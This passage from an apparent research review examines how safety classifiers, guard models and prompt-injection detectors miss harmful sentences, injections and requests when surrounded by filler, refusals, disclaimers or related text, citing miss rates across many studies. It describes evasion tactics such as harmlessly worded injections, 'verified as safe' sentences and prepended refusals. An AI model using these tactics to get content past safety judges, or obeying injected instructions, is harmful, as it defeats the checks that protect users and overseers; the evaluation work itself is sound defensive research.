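Better evidence about sentences comes from Ghorbanpour and Fraser, who asked models to pick out the harmful sentences in a numbered list. They drew the sentences at random from three datasets, which cover toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech. About a third of the toxic and offensive sentences are implicit, as are 87% of the hateful ones. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which are general language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the length of the prompt, how much of it was harmful, and the position and explicitness of the harmful sentences. They ran each setting 128 times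 with different random sentences.

They also gave the models each sentence alone, with a yes-or-no question. The table shows the results for equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and the percentage of all sentences that each model flagged.

| Sentences | Model | Recall, all | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | False alarms |
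|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Llama 3 | 98% | 99% | 97% | 30% |
| Toxic | Qwen2.5 | 93% | 98% | 88% | 13% |
| Toxic | Mistral | 97% | 99% | 95% | 30% |
| Offensive | Llama 3 | 87% | 94% | 81% | 58% |
| Offensive | Qwen2.5 | 73% | 87% | 59% | 32% |
| Offensive | Mistral | 81% | 90% | 72% | 47% |
| Hateful | Llama 3 | 92% | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Hateful | Qwen2.5 | 79% | 89% | 69% | 31% |
| Hateful | Mistral | 93% | 98% | 89% | 59% |

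The high recall comes in large part from indiscriminate flagging. Llama 3 caught 92% of the hateful sentences but also flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5 was more selective and missed more hateful sentences, especially implicit ones.

When the same sentences appeared in a list, recall was lower on all three datasets. Ghorbanpour and Fraser show the size of the drop only in graphs. The models also flagged fewer sentences in a list, and the number flagged was close to the true number of harmful ones. Part of the drop in recall therefore comes from the models flagging fewer sentences overall.

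For example, suppose 5 sentences in a list of 20 are toxic. At the rates in the table, Llama 3 would flag all 5 toxic sentences and 4 or 5 of the 15 harmless ones if it classified each sentence alone. If it flagged only 5 sentences when given the whole list, and 4 of them were toxic, its recall would fall to 80%, but its false alarm rate would fall from 30% to 7%. Many moderators would prefer the second result. In the experiments, precision and macro-F1 were sometimes higher for lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens than for single sentences.

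Caution is only part of the explanation. In a separate test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Precision fell, as expected, because each added sentence was another chance for a false alarm. Recall also fell, even though the number of harmful sentences had not changed, which is dilution at the sentence level. The models still marked roughly the right number of sentences as harmful, but they increasingly picked the wrong ones.

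### The effect of the harmful share

In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, macro-F1 peaks or levels off when about 25% of the prompt is harmful, while precision and recall for harmful sentences keep rising up to 50%, the highest share tested. The paper's abstract and results section seem to disagree because they fit different measures. The abstract says performance peaks at 25%, which fits macro-F1. The results section first reports that performance improves on every measure as the harmful share rises, which fits precision and recall.

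This can happen because macro-F1 also counts performance on harmless sentences. The invented results below are for two sets of 400 sentences.

| | 25% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences flagged | 70 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 30 of 300 | 50 of 200 |
| Precision | 70% | 75% |
| Recall | 70% | 75% |
| F1, harmful sentences | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| F1, harmless sentences | 0.90 | 0.75 |
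| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Precision and recall both rise by 5 points, but macro-F1 falls and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser attribute their results to the models becoming more likely to label any sentence harmful when the prompt contained more harmful text. The higher recall at a 50% share therefore partly reflects this tendency, not just better detection.

The paper is also inconsistent about the lowest share, which is 1% in the abstract but 5% in the methods and graphs. A 1% share of a 600-token prompt would be 6 tokens, much less than one of their sentences, so 5% is almost certainly the lowest share they tested.

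At a harmful share of 5%, a 600-token prompt contains one harmful sentence and a 6,000-token prompt contains ten. Only the shortest prompt with the lowest share resembles the gardening notice, where a single rude sentence makes up 4.8% of the text. The other settings contain several harmful sentences and measure how many of them a model finds.

The random lists also lack the flow of a real document. This could make a harmful sentence easier to find, since the model does not have to follow an argument, or harder, since the list has no common topic for the sentence to stand out against. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

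### Position and explicitness

To test the effect of position, the researchers used 1,500-token prompts with a 25% harmful share, or about 12 harmful sentences out of 50. They put these sentences in the first, middle or last third of the prompt, or spread them throughout.

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning and worst when they came at the end. Mistral did slightly better on toxic and offensive sentences when they came in the middle than when they came at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral's attention layers cover the middle of a prompt more densely, but they did not test this. Results for spread-out sentences were usually close to the average of the three positions, so grouping harmful sentences together seems to have made little difference in itself.

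Single words showed a different pattern in the refusal experiments, where the middle was the weakest position and the end was usually the strongest. Neither ranking of positions looks like a general rule. The two tasks have little in common, since one model had to list sentences and the other had to decide whether to answer.

All three models detected explicit sentences better than implicit ones, with higher precision, recall and macro-F1. When sentences were judged alone, Qwen2.5's recall was 27 points lower for implicit offensive sentences than for explicit ones. For toxic comments, the same gap was only 3 points for Llama 3, but Llama 3 also flagged more than twice as many of the harmless comments as Qwen2.5 did.

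### Unrelated and hateful sentences in search results

Search systems provide evidence about how models react to one sentence added to a coherent text. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested whether an added sentence lowers a passage's relevance score. It covered five retrievers, which select passages from a large collection; four rerankers, which reorder the best candidates; and two language models used as relevance judges, which score a passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). None of these models is a safety classifier.

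The researchers inserted random sentences into relevant passages averaging 58 words. In a separate test, they inserted keywords from the search query into unrelated passages. The table shows how often the altered passages ranked in the top five or received a perfect score.

| Model | Sentence at start | Sentence at end | Keywords at start, once | Keywords at start, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
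| Retrievers (top five) | 33–66% | 54–84% | 0.4–5% | 13–32% |
| Rerankers (top five) | 42–74% | 88–97% | 7–28% | 32–43% |
| GPT-4o (score of 3) | 53% | 31% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (score of 3) | 23% | 18% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Inserting a random sentence makes a relevant passage slightly worse, while inserting keywords makes an irrelevant passage look better. The keywords are also ordinary search terms unrelated to harm. The difference between the columns therefore comes from the host passages and the task as well as the size of the insertion, so it does not show that sentences evade detection better than words.

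Some of the high scores are also correct, because a passage that answers the question still answers it after someone adds an unrelated sentence. GPT-4o gave a score of at least 2 to 98% of the passages with a sentence added at the start, and its instructions define 2 as an answer that may be "hidden amongst extraneous information". The perfect scores are harder to defend because the instructions reserve them for passages dedicated to the query.

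The results for hateful sentences are more relevant to safety. Tamber and Lin took the sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and compared them with random sentences of similar length. With all nine retrievers and rerankers, passages with a hateful sentence reached the top five more often than passages with a random one. GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 41% of the passages with a hateful sentence and 63% of those with a random one. The hateful content apparently lowered its scores, but not strongly, and its instructions did not mention harmful content.

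Tamber and Lin then told GPT-4o to give a score of 0 to any passage with irrelevant harmful content, and not to give a 3 to any passage with unrelated material. On one of two sets of queries, the share of passages with hateful sentences that scored at least 2 fell from 77% to 17%, averaged over different positions and numbers of inserted sentences. The model could therefore recognise most of the hateful sentences when it was told to penalise them.

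The stricter prompt widened the average gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores on ordinary passages from 0.56 to 0.64 points on the first set of queries, and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the second. Passages containing random sentences also still scored too high. On the first set, the share with perfect scores fell from 43% to 10%, but 90% still scored 2 or more.

The researchers also trained two small classifiers to detect altered passages. They trained both on examples with inserted keywords, whole queries and sentences, but the inserted sentences were hateful for one classifier and random for the other. The table gives the range of error rates across seven sets of passages.

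| Training sentences | Hateful sentences missed | Random sentences missed | Keywords missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.4–5.3% | 12.2–26.3% | 0–1.1% | 0.4–12.6% |
| Random | 0.6–12.7% | 0.5–8.9% | 0–0.5% | 0.3–3.2% |

A classifier trained for the purpose can find a hateful sentence in a short passage very reliably. Both classifiers missed hateful sentences most often in passages from COVID-19 research, which average 156 words. They missed fewer than 1% in another medical collection with passages of 233 words, so length does not explain the failures, but unfamiliar subject matter or style may. The highest false alarm rate, 12.6%, was on text from an informal finance forum, and Tamber and Lin suspect that coarse language caused the errors. The low miss rates may also overstate how well the classifiers work, because machine-written hate can have repetitive patterns that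 are easy to learn.

### Harmless wording with a harmful role

Some sentences are dangerous because of what they do in a text. If someone added "Reply to this notice only in emoji" to the gardening notice, members would take it as a joke, but an AI assistant summarising the notice might obey it. Such a sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction inside a text that diverts an AI system from the user's task.

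*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small detectors built to catch such instructions: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. One experiment used instructions with harmful wording, such as a scam, and instructions with harmless wording, such as a request to translate the reply. Each instruction appeared both alone and inside a document. The table gives the average attack probability each detector assigned.

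| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The second column matters most because an instruction becomes this kind of injection only when it sits inside a document. An ideal detector would give its highest scores there or in the last column. Instead, placing harmlessly worded instructions in a document lowered ProtectAI-v2's average score for them from 0.523 to 0.070. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model scored these instructions near zero in both settings.

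Biswas set each detector's threshold at the score at which it flagged 1% of a set of harmless standalone prompts. These thresholds were very low, and the averages of 0.070 and 0.005 are each above their own detector's threshold, so the low averages do not prove that the detectors missed the instructions. The miss rates from the main test, which placed 150 harmlessly worded injections at the ends of documents, are more informative.

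| Detector | Threshold | Injections missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 69% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.004 | 69% | 14.5% | 0.63 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.021 | 97% | 2.7% | 0.59 |

ProtectAI-v2's AUROC is below 0.5, so it usually scored a harmless document higher than one with an injection. Changing the threshold could not fix that. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the injections.

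The kind of surrounding text mattered, not just its length. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. The instruction was the same size and took up about the same share of the text in both cases, so the formula for dilution by averaging cannot explain the difference. A coherent host text seems to make the instruction look like an ordinary part of the document. Truncation cannot explain the misses, because the longest input in the main test was 206 tokens and the detectors can process 512.

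Biswas gave the injections, along with 60 others that had harmful wording, to two small chat models with no other protection. The models followed 41% and 43% of them, and both followed the emoji instructions every time. The injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model asked to look for injections, did better than the three detectors at the same task. Its AUROC was 0.91, so it could usually tell an injection from a harmless document. It still missed 81% of injections at a threshold set on standalone prompts, but a better threshold could prevent many of these misses, which was not the case for the three detectors.

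Biswas also examined whether a low score is good evidence that a text is safe. The usual measure, calibration error, groups texts by score and compares each group's average score with its proportion of attacks. This can hide serious failures when attacks are rare. For example, if a detector gives a score of 0.01 to each of 1,000 texts, 10 of which contain injection attacks, the average score equals the proportion of attacks. The calibration error is therefore 0, even though the detector has recognised none of the attacks. Measured on the 10 attacks alone, the error is 0.99.

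The larger Prompt-Guard-2 showed a similar gap on injected scams and misinformation, with a calibration error of 0.06 over all the texts and 0.91 over the injections alone. Biswas proposes a further measure, severity:

S = the average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks,

where p is the detector's score. S was at least 0.99 for every detector in every test with enough misses to measure. Much of this follows from the thresholds, since a missed attack must score below 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, and S must then exceed 0.996. The average scores of the missed attacks, roughly 0.001 to 0.007, are better evidence that most were not near misses. Sending only the borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore not catch many of them.

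### When a sentence is easier to detect than a word

The span studies seem to conflict on whether longer harmful stretches are easier to find. In Toxic Spans, long spans were harder to find than single words. Atil and colleagues found that most models did much better when a whole sentence was toxic than when only part of it was. The scoring probably explains some of this difference. A model that marks every word gets a perfect score on an entirely toxic sentence, but for a long span inside a comment, a model has to find where the span begins and ends.

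When a classifier judges the whole text, an inserted sentence should be easier to detect than a shorter phrase if it contains an openly harmful word and makes clear how the writer is using it. "Anyone who plants tulips is an idiot and should stay at home" contains the same insult as "Dear idiotic members", but it leaves less doubt that the writer means it. If the language model also raises the scores of the surrounding words, the sentence gives a classifier that averages those scores more evidence than a single word would.

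A harmful sentence with no openly offensive word can be harder to detect than a single slur. "How nice that the tulip growers have finally learned which end of a spade to hold" is 16 words long and insults only by implication. Qwen2.5 missed 41% of implicit offensive sentences even when it judged each one alone, so checking one sentence at a time or shortening the host text would not solve this problem. In the Persian tweets, implicit hate took up a larger share of the text than explicit hate but was still much harder to detect. Within a short text, detection therefore seems to depend more on how openly a sentence expresses harm than on how many words it adds.

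## Harmless text added to harmful content

A writer can change the text around a harmful sentence without changing the sentence itself. Suppose a notice consists of the sentence "Anyone who plants tulips is an idiot and should stay at home". Adding a list of planting dates lowers the share of the text that is harmful. Adding an equally long paragraph that thanks the volunteers for a lovely season lowers the share by the same amount, but also makes the notice sound friendly.

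Both effects can change a verdict. In the pooling illustration, it takes more than 48 neutral tokens to bring the notice's average score below 0. If the added tokens were friendly and scored −8 instead of −2, it would take only 13. The average cannot fall below the average score of the added text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector with mean pooling flagged every harmful prompt even after 256 harmless sentences, at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate. Text with unusually low scores could still have pushed the average below that threshold.

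The clearest way to separate the two effects is to change the kind of added text while keeping the amount the same. Biswas did this by comparing a coherent document with meaningless padding. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) also varied the kind of text. Adding random harmless emails did not reduce its detector's recall, and adding the emails with the lowest risk scores reduced it only modestly. Repeating ordinary words that the detector had learned to associate with safety, such as "please" and "design", made it miss attacks, but an attacker would have to know the detector's weights to choose these words.

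Like word edits, added text must also leave the content harmful. For example, adding "That is what one visitor shouted before we asked him to leave" would turn the insult about tulip growers into a quotation.

### Early tests on toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) came close to testing the effect of the share of harmful text alone. Their program copied runs of harmless words from a toxic comment and pasted them at its end, which added no new topic or tone. BERT's recall fell from 91.4% to 88.2% on Wikipedia comments and from 72.1% to 65.0% on tweets. The program could only repeat words already in the comment, so the harmful share cannot have fallen very far. Misspelling or otherwise disguising the toxic words lowered recall much further, to 60.8% on Wikipedia comments and 31.3% on tweets.

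*No offence, Bert* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) tested 14 English toxicity classifiers by adding strongly positive words to the phrase "I hate you", or to a ruder version for classifiers that scored the original below 0.5. Nine added words were enough to bring the score below 0.5 on almost every classifier. One classifier needed 23 words, and another still flagged the phrase after 252, when it reached its length limit.

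Adding nine words to a three-word harmful phrase cut the harmful share of the text from 100% to 25%, but that share does not fully explain the classifiers' scores. One classifier's score stayed at 1.00 through the first seven added words, fell to 0.03 with the eighth and rose to 0.59 with the ninth. For another classifier, it took 23 separate positive words to bring the score down, but one positive sentence, probably about 20 words long, cut it from 0.999 to 0.002. The added text was about as long in both cases, so a coherent positive sentence apparently has a much stronger effect than a string of positive words.

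These results come from tests of one very short phrase, and they did not hold equally for commercial services. Perspective API's score fell only from 0.90 with one added word to 0.85 with 16. Adding individual words also had less effect on longer comments. On a public set of comments, adding 50 positive words lowered a DistilBERT classifier's F1 only from 0.80 to 0.79, while adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44.

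To defend against added text, Berezin and colleagues trained the DistilBERT classifier on comments that contained it. This brought F1 to 0.82 against both kinds of addition, the same as on unaltered comments. However, training on one kind worked less well against the other. A classifier trained on added words had a recall of only 68% on comments with added sentences. One trained on added sentences had a recall of 93% on comments with added words, but a precision of only 57%. The researchers conclude that training has to cover both kinds.

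### Refusals added to harmful responses

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 chatbot responses. Human annotators had labelled half of the responses harmful. The researchers left each response intact and added long passages in which the chatbot apologises and declines to help. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each judge missed.

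| Judge | Response alone | Refusal added after | Refusals added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Before harmless text was added, WildGuard had the lowest miss rate and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless responses. Afterwards, it labelled every response safe, so it missed all the harmful ones.

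The HarmBench judge's miss rate rose by 12 percentage points, to 24%. The paper's discussion gives the increase as 0.24, which does not match its table but does match the result of a different test, in which a language model rewrote the responses as stories. That test is better evidence about tone, because it changed the style without adding a separate block of harmless text. Miss rates in that test rose by 24 points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard, but fell by 2 for Llama Guard 3. A human annotator gave the stories the same labels as the original responses.

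Adding refusals lowers the harmful share of a response and also changes its apparent purpose. The amount of text clearly matters for HarmBench, whose miss rate reached 94% when the researchers lengthened the refusal to at least 8,000 characters. But a smaller harmful share cannot explain why ShieldGemma missed fewer responses with a refusal after them than with nothing added, or why HarmBench's miss rate returned to 12% when the researchers added a second refusal at the start. WildGuard's developers designed it to recognise refusals, so it may have treated the whole response as a refusal. With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little.

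### Plain filler and repeated verdicts

Two comparisons from autumn 2026 are more recent. The first, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested how plain filler affects six systems. Five were general language models used as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models. The sixth, Jev, returns probabilities for questions a developer sets in advance.

The filler was a harmless paragraph repeated until it reached the required length. The researchers split 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens of it around each harmful request, or put 4,000 tokens entirely before or after the request. A 15-token request would make up about 1.5% of the shortest texts and 0.1% of the longest. Each system missed between 0% and 5% of the requests it had flagged without filler, regardless of the filler's amount or position. Jev missed 3% to 4% of the requests from one of two collections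 when the filler surrounded them, but it did no worse with 16,000 tokens than with 1,000.

This seems to show that current judges can ignore filler, but the requests were probably too easy. Dilution should matter most for texts that score only just above the threshold. The researchers measured this distance as

margin = max(p − 0.70, s − 2.0),

where p is the highest probability that a judge gives to any listed hazard and s is its severity score. They meant to compare requests near the threshold with requests far above it. By Jev's scores, however, the supposedly borderline requests had an average margin of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the others. Neither group was borderline, and Li and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Repeated filler may also be easier to ignore than a realistic document, as the meaningless padding was in Biswas's experiment.

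A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. To measure this, Li and colleagues submitted every unaltered request two more times. Jev's decision differed from its first one in 1.0% of repeats, while the language models' decisions differed in 4.8% to 8.6%. For the language models, a 5% success rate for filler could therefore be due to chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of chance, because a change from "block" to "review" counts as disagreement but not as a successful evasion.

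### Added text that changes the tone

In the second comparison, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested short additions that change how a chatbot's reply sounds. It placed fixed passages before or after 300 harmful replies that were otherwise unchanged. Some passages changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. Others added a claim, for example that the material was for a university course.

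The table gives the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that each addition changed. The last row gives repeat disagreement, here the percentage of replies that did not get the same verdict three times in a row. Llama Guard 4's figure comes from replies with added text, because the researchers could not repeat the test on the originals.

| Added text | Words | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
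|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before (tone) | 41 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Ethical reflection before (tone) | 44 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Show of reasoning before (tone) | 39 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Warning after (tone) | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| University course before (claim) | 22 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Brief refusal before (claim) | 28 | 19.9% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
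| Repeat disagreement | – | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The tone-only additions, which also included a lecture appended to harmless refusals, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. They changed at most 0.6% for each of the other language-model judges. The first two rates are small, but several times the rate at which those judges disagree with themselves when rerun on the same text. The ethical reflection, for instance, changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and 5 from "safe" to "unsafe", a difference that was not statistically significant.

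The drop in the share of harmful text explains very little of this. What the added text implied about the reply mattered much more than its length. A 28-word refusal changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, while a 41-word disclaimer changed only 2.8%. The 30-word warning changed no correct verdicts, and it led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed.

The repeat disagreement rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. Suppose a judge gives a text its less common verdict with probability p, independently each time. Two verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), while three are not all the same with probability 3p(1 − p). Zhou and colleagues' three-verdict measure would therefore be 1.5 times as high as a comparison of pairs, even for the same judge.

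Random variation does not explain the largest effects. When Zhou and colleagues scored each altered reply three times and took the majority verdict, the brief refusal still changed 18.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. The university course claim changed 11.9% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts in all three attempts, so running the same judge again would not have helped much.

### Why judges react differently

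Part of the difference comes from a judge's instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content. The effect of the brief refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included a warning that a reply could refuse first and then give harmful details, but that warning alone was not enough to prevent the larger effect.

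A detector's training also affects how it responds to added text. Biswas added a sentence to malicious texts to tell the detector that the content was verified as safe. The miss rate rose from 71% to 81% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 56% to 4% for the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2. The added sentence was an attempt to manipulate an AI system, which is what Prompt-Guard-2's developers trained it to detect.

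Harmless context can also make a guard model less likely to flag anything. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) added Wikipedia documents to the context of safe and unsafe questions, and the guard models' verdicts shifted towards "safe" for both. This corrected some false alarms but made the models miss some harmful questions, much as raising the threshold for flagging would. The paper suggests that the models either associate informational text with safety or default to "safe" when the context is complicated.

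Safeguards can give very different results even when the added text is the same. Chu and colleagues placed each of 94 hateful passages among three news texts, so that the passage made up roughly a fifth of the combined text. They then asked chatbots to translate the combined text, with a safeguard checking the input first. The table shows how often Qwen3 produced a harmful translation. Qwen3 itself almost never refused, so these rates are close to the safeguards' miss rates.

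| Safeguard | Hateful passage alone | Among news texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a drop of at least 0.25 for all four safeguards, but the Moderation API's results do not fit that claim. Adding the news texts barely raised its miss rate, while all three versions of Llama Guard failed on most of the same inputs. The comparison favours the Moderation API, though, because Chu and colleagues had used it to select the harmful passages.

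Newer judges are not reliably less affected by added harmless text. Llama Guard 3 did only somewhat better than its predecessors on the news texts, and Llama Guard 4 was the least robust model on unsafe questions in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which combines text, images, audio and video, adding two more harmless parts lowered one current guard's recall from 79% to 60% and another's from 73% to 56%, but a third guard's recall rose from 76% to 79%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, no addition had a measurable effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so a guard model can be robust to changes of tone.

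The strongest current general models look much less affected by added harmless text than the classifiers of 2023, but nobody has tested both generations with the same additions. Thousands of tokens of filler had little or no effect on GPT-6 Astra's verdicts, whereas nine positive words changed almost every older classifier's verdict. The newer test added neutral filler to openly harmful requests, while the older one added words chosen for their positive tone to a mild insult.

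## Harmful passages in long documents

Li and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with up to 16,000 tokens of one repeated paragraph, and current judges still flagged nearly all the requests. Most guard models did much worse in a test by Chen and colleagues, which used real encyclopedia text and a wider range of harmful samples. The longest documents in that test had 32,768 words, or roughly 43,000 tokens, while the prompts Ghorbanpour and Fraser used had at most 6,000 tokens.

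### Separating share from length

The SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack) test inserts a short labelled sample, the needle, into a host text, the haystack. Chen and colleagues drew about 15,200 harmful and harmless samples from 17 public safety benchmarks. Some are chatbot prompts, and others are prompts with the chatbot's responses. Average sample lengths in the source benchmarks range from 8 to 272 words, so the insertions range from a sentence to a passage.

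The researchers made the host text by cutting 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into pieces of at most 2,048 characters. They ran several guard models on every piece and discarded any that at least one model flagged. This ensures that the label depends only on the sample. It also selects text that guard models rate as especially harmless, which may pull verdicts towards "safe" more strongly than ordinary text would.

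The finished documents have eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The sample sits at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters of the way through or at the end. For a document of L words and a sample of x words at position p, the filler before the sample has

(L − x) × p words.

An 80-word sample a quarter of the way through a 256-word document has 44 words before it and 132 after it. Each sample appears once among random articles and once among articles on similar topics, which gives 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless documents at each length.

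In these documents, the harmful share falls as the length rises, so either change could cause a drop in detection. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues use the control documents described earlier, which contain only copies of a harmful sample. An 80-word sample appears about three times in the shortest control documents and about 410 times in the longest.

| Average unsafe recall | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
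|---|---|---|---|
| Sample surrounded by filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

If length lowers recall as much in documents padded with filler as in documents that repeat the harmful request, it accounts for 17.9 of the 50.9 points lost. The falling share of harmful text accounts for the other 33.0 points, or about two thirds. This split is approximate because hundreds of copies of one request make a very strange document, and a guard model might react to the repetition itself.

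### Differences between guard models

The paper's abstract describes the loss as "more than 50%", but this means percentage points, and the relative drop in recall is about 67%. The paper's count of 15 guard models includes two versions of Qwen3Guard twice, once in a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and once in a loose mode that counts it as safe, so its table covers only 13 distinct models. The averages above leave out the loose rows. With all 15 rows, recall falls from 73.1% to 23.0%.

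The table below shows some of the models. The false alarm rates follow from the published recall for harmless documents.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
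| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 57% | 44% | 39% | 31% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

WildGuard's detection fell the most, from 1,900 of the 2,200 harmful documents at the shortest length to 2 at the longest. Detection fell the least for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, by 15 points, and its false alarm rate barely changed. Its results also varied the least in Zhou and colleagues' tests of tone.

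Average recall falls with each increase in document length, but some models recover slightly, so Chen and colleagues' statement that recall falls "monotonically" is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuard V2's recall rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768. NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also did slightly better at the longest length than at 16,384 words.

A loss in points can mislead when models start from different levels. PolyGuard and ShieldGemma both lost about 41 points, but PolyGuard still caught half of the harmful documents and ShieldGemma caught none. ShieldGemma's zeros may be partly due to the context length of its base model, Gemma 2, which is 8,192 tokens according to the *gemma 2 report*. A document of 16,384 words far exceeds that limit, but one of 4,096 words fits within it, so the limit cannot explain the fall to 7% at that length.

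Some errors come from unreadable output rather than wrong classifications. At the longest length, WildGuard gave unreadable output for 40% of the documents and NemotronGuard V3 for 36%. The researchers count such output as wrong whatever the correct label, so it lowers recall and raises the false alarm rate. This is why WildGuard seems to flag 43% of long harmless documents while catching almost no harmful ones.

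Most of the other models flagged fewer documents, both harmful and harmless, as length increased. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-Gen's recall fell from 88% to 33%, and its false alarm rate fell from 15% to 5%. Comparing its loose mode at 256 words with its strict mode at 32,768 words is fairer, because the false alarm rates are nearly equal, at 4% and 5%. Recall in that comparison falls from 57% to 33%, a drop of about 23 points instead of 54. More than half of the drop in strict mode therefore comes from a general shift towards "safe", and the rest from a weaker ability to tell harmful documents from harmless ones.

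### Share, position and kind of filler

Chen and colleagues also grouped the documents by the share of the text that was harmful. When the harmful sample made up at least half of the document, average recall was 73.7% for prompts and 83.5% for responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, recall was 31.7% and 33.6%.

These figures alone don't separate the effect of share from the effect of document length. An 80-word sample drops below 0.5% only in documents of more than 16,000 words, so the group with the lowest share consists mostly of very long texts. The grouping also mixes sentences with longer passages. A 20-word sample in 4,096 words has about the same share as a 160-word sample in 32,768, so the results can't show whether a passage is easier to find than a sentence when both make up the same share of a document.

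Position mattered more as documents grew longer. For prompts, recall for harmful text at the two ends was 7 points higher than in the interior at 256 words and 31 points higher at 16,384. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and the beginning was the best position at every length. The researchers suggest that guard models check either end of a prompt for a user's instructions, and the start of a response for signs of refusal or compliance. The advantage of the ends shrank at the longest length, where recall for samples at the end of a prompt dropped from 55% to 31%. The middle was also the weakest position for single words in the refusal experiments, but not for the sentences in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists.

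Filler on a related topic raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random articles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which text about a risky subject makes the model more sensitive to risk. If that is right, related filler should also cause more false alarms on harmless samples. By contrast, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested 16 language models on long inputs and found that relevant context made the models' own answers more likely to be unsafe. A guard model only labels the text, whereas a chatbot can use the extra material in its answer.

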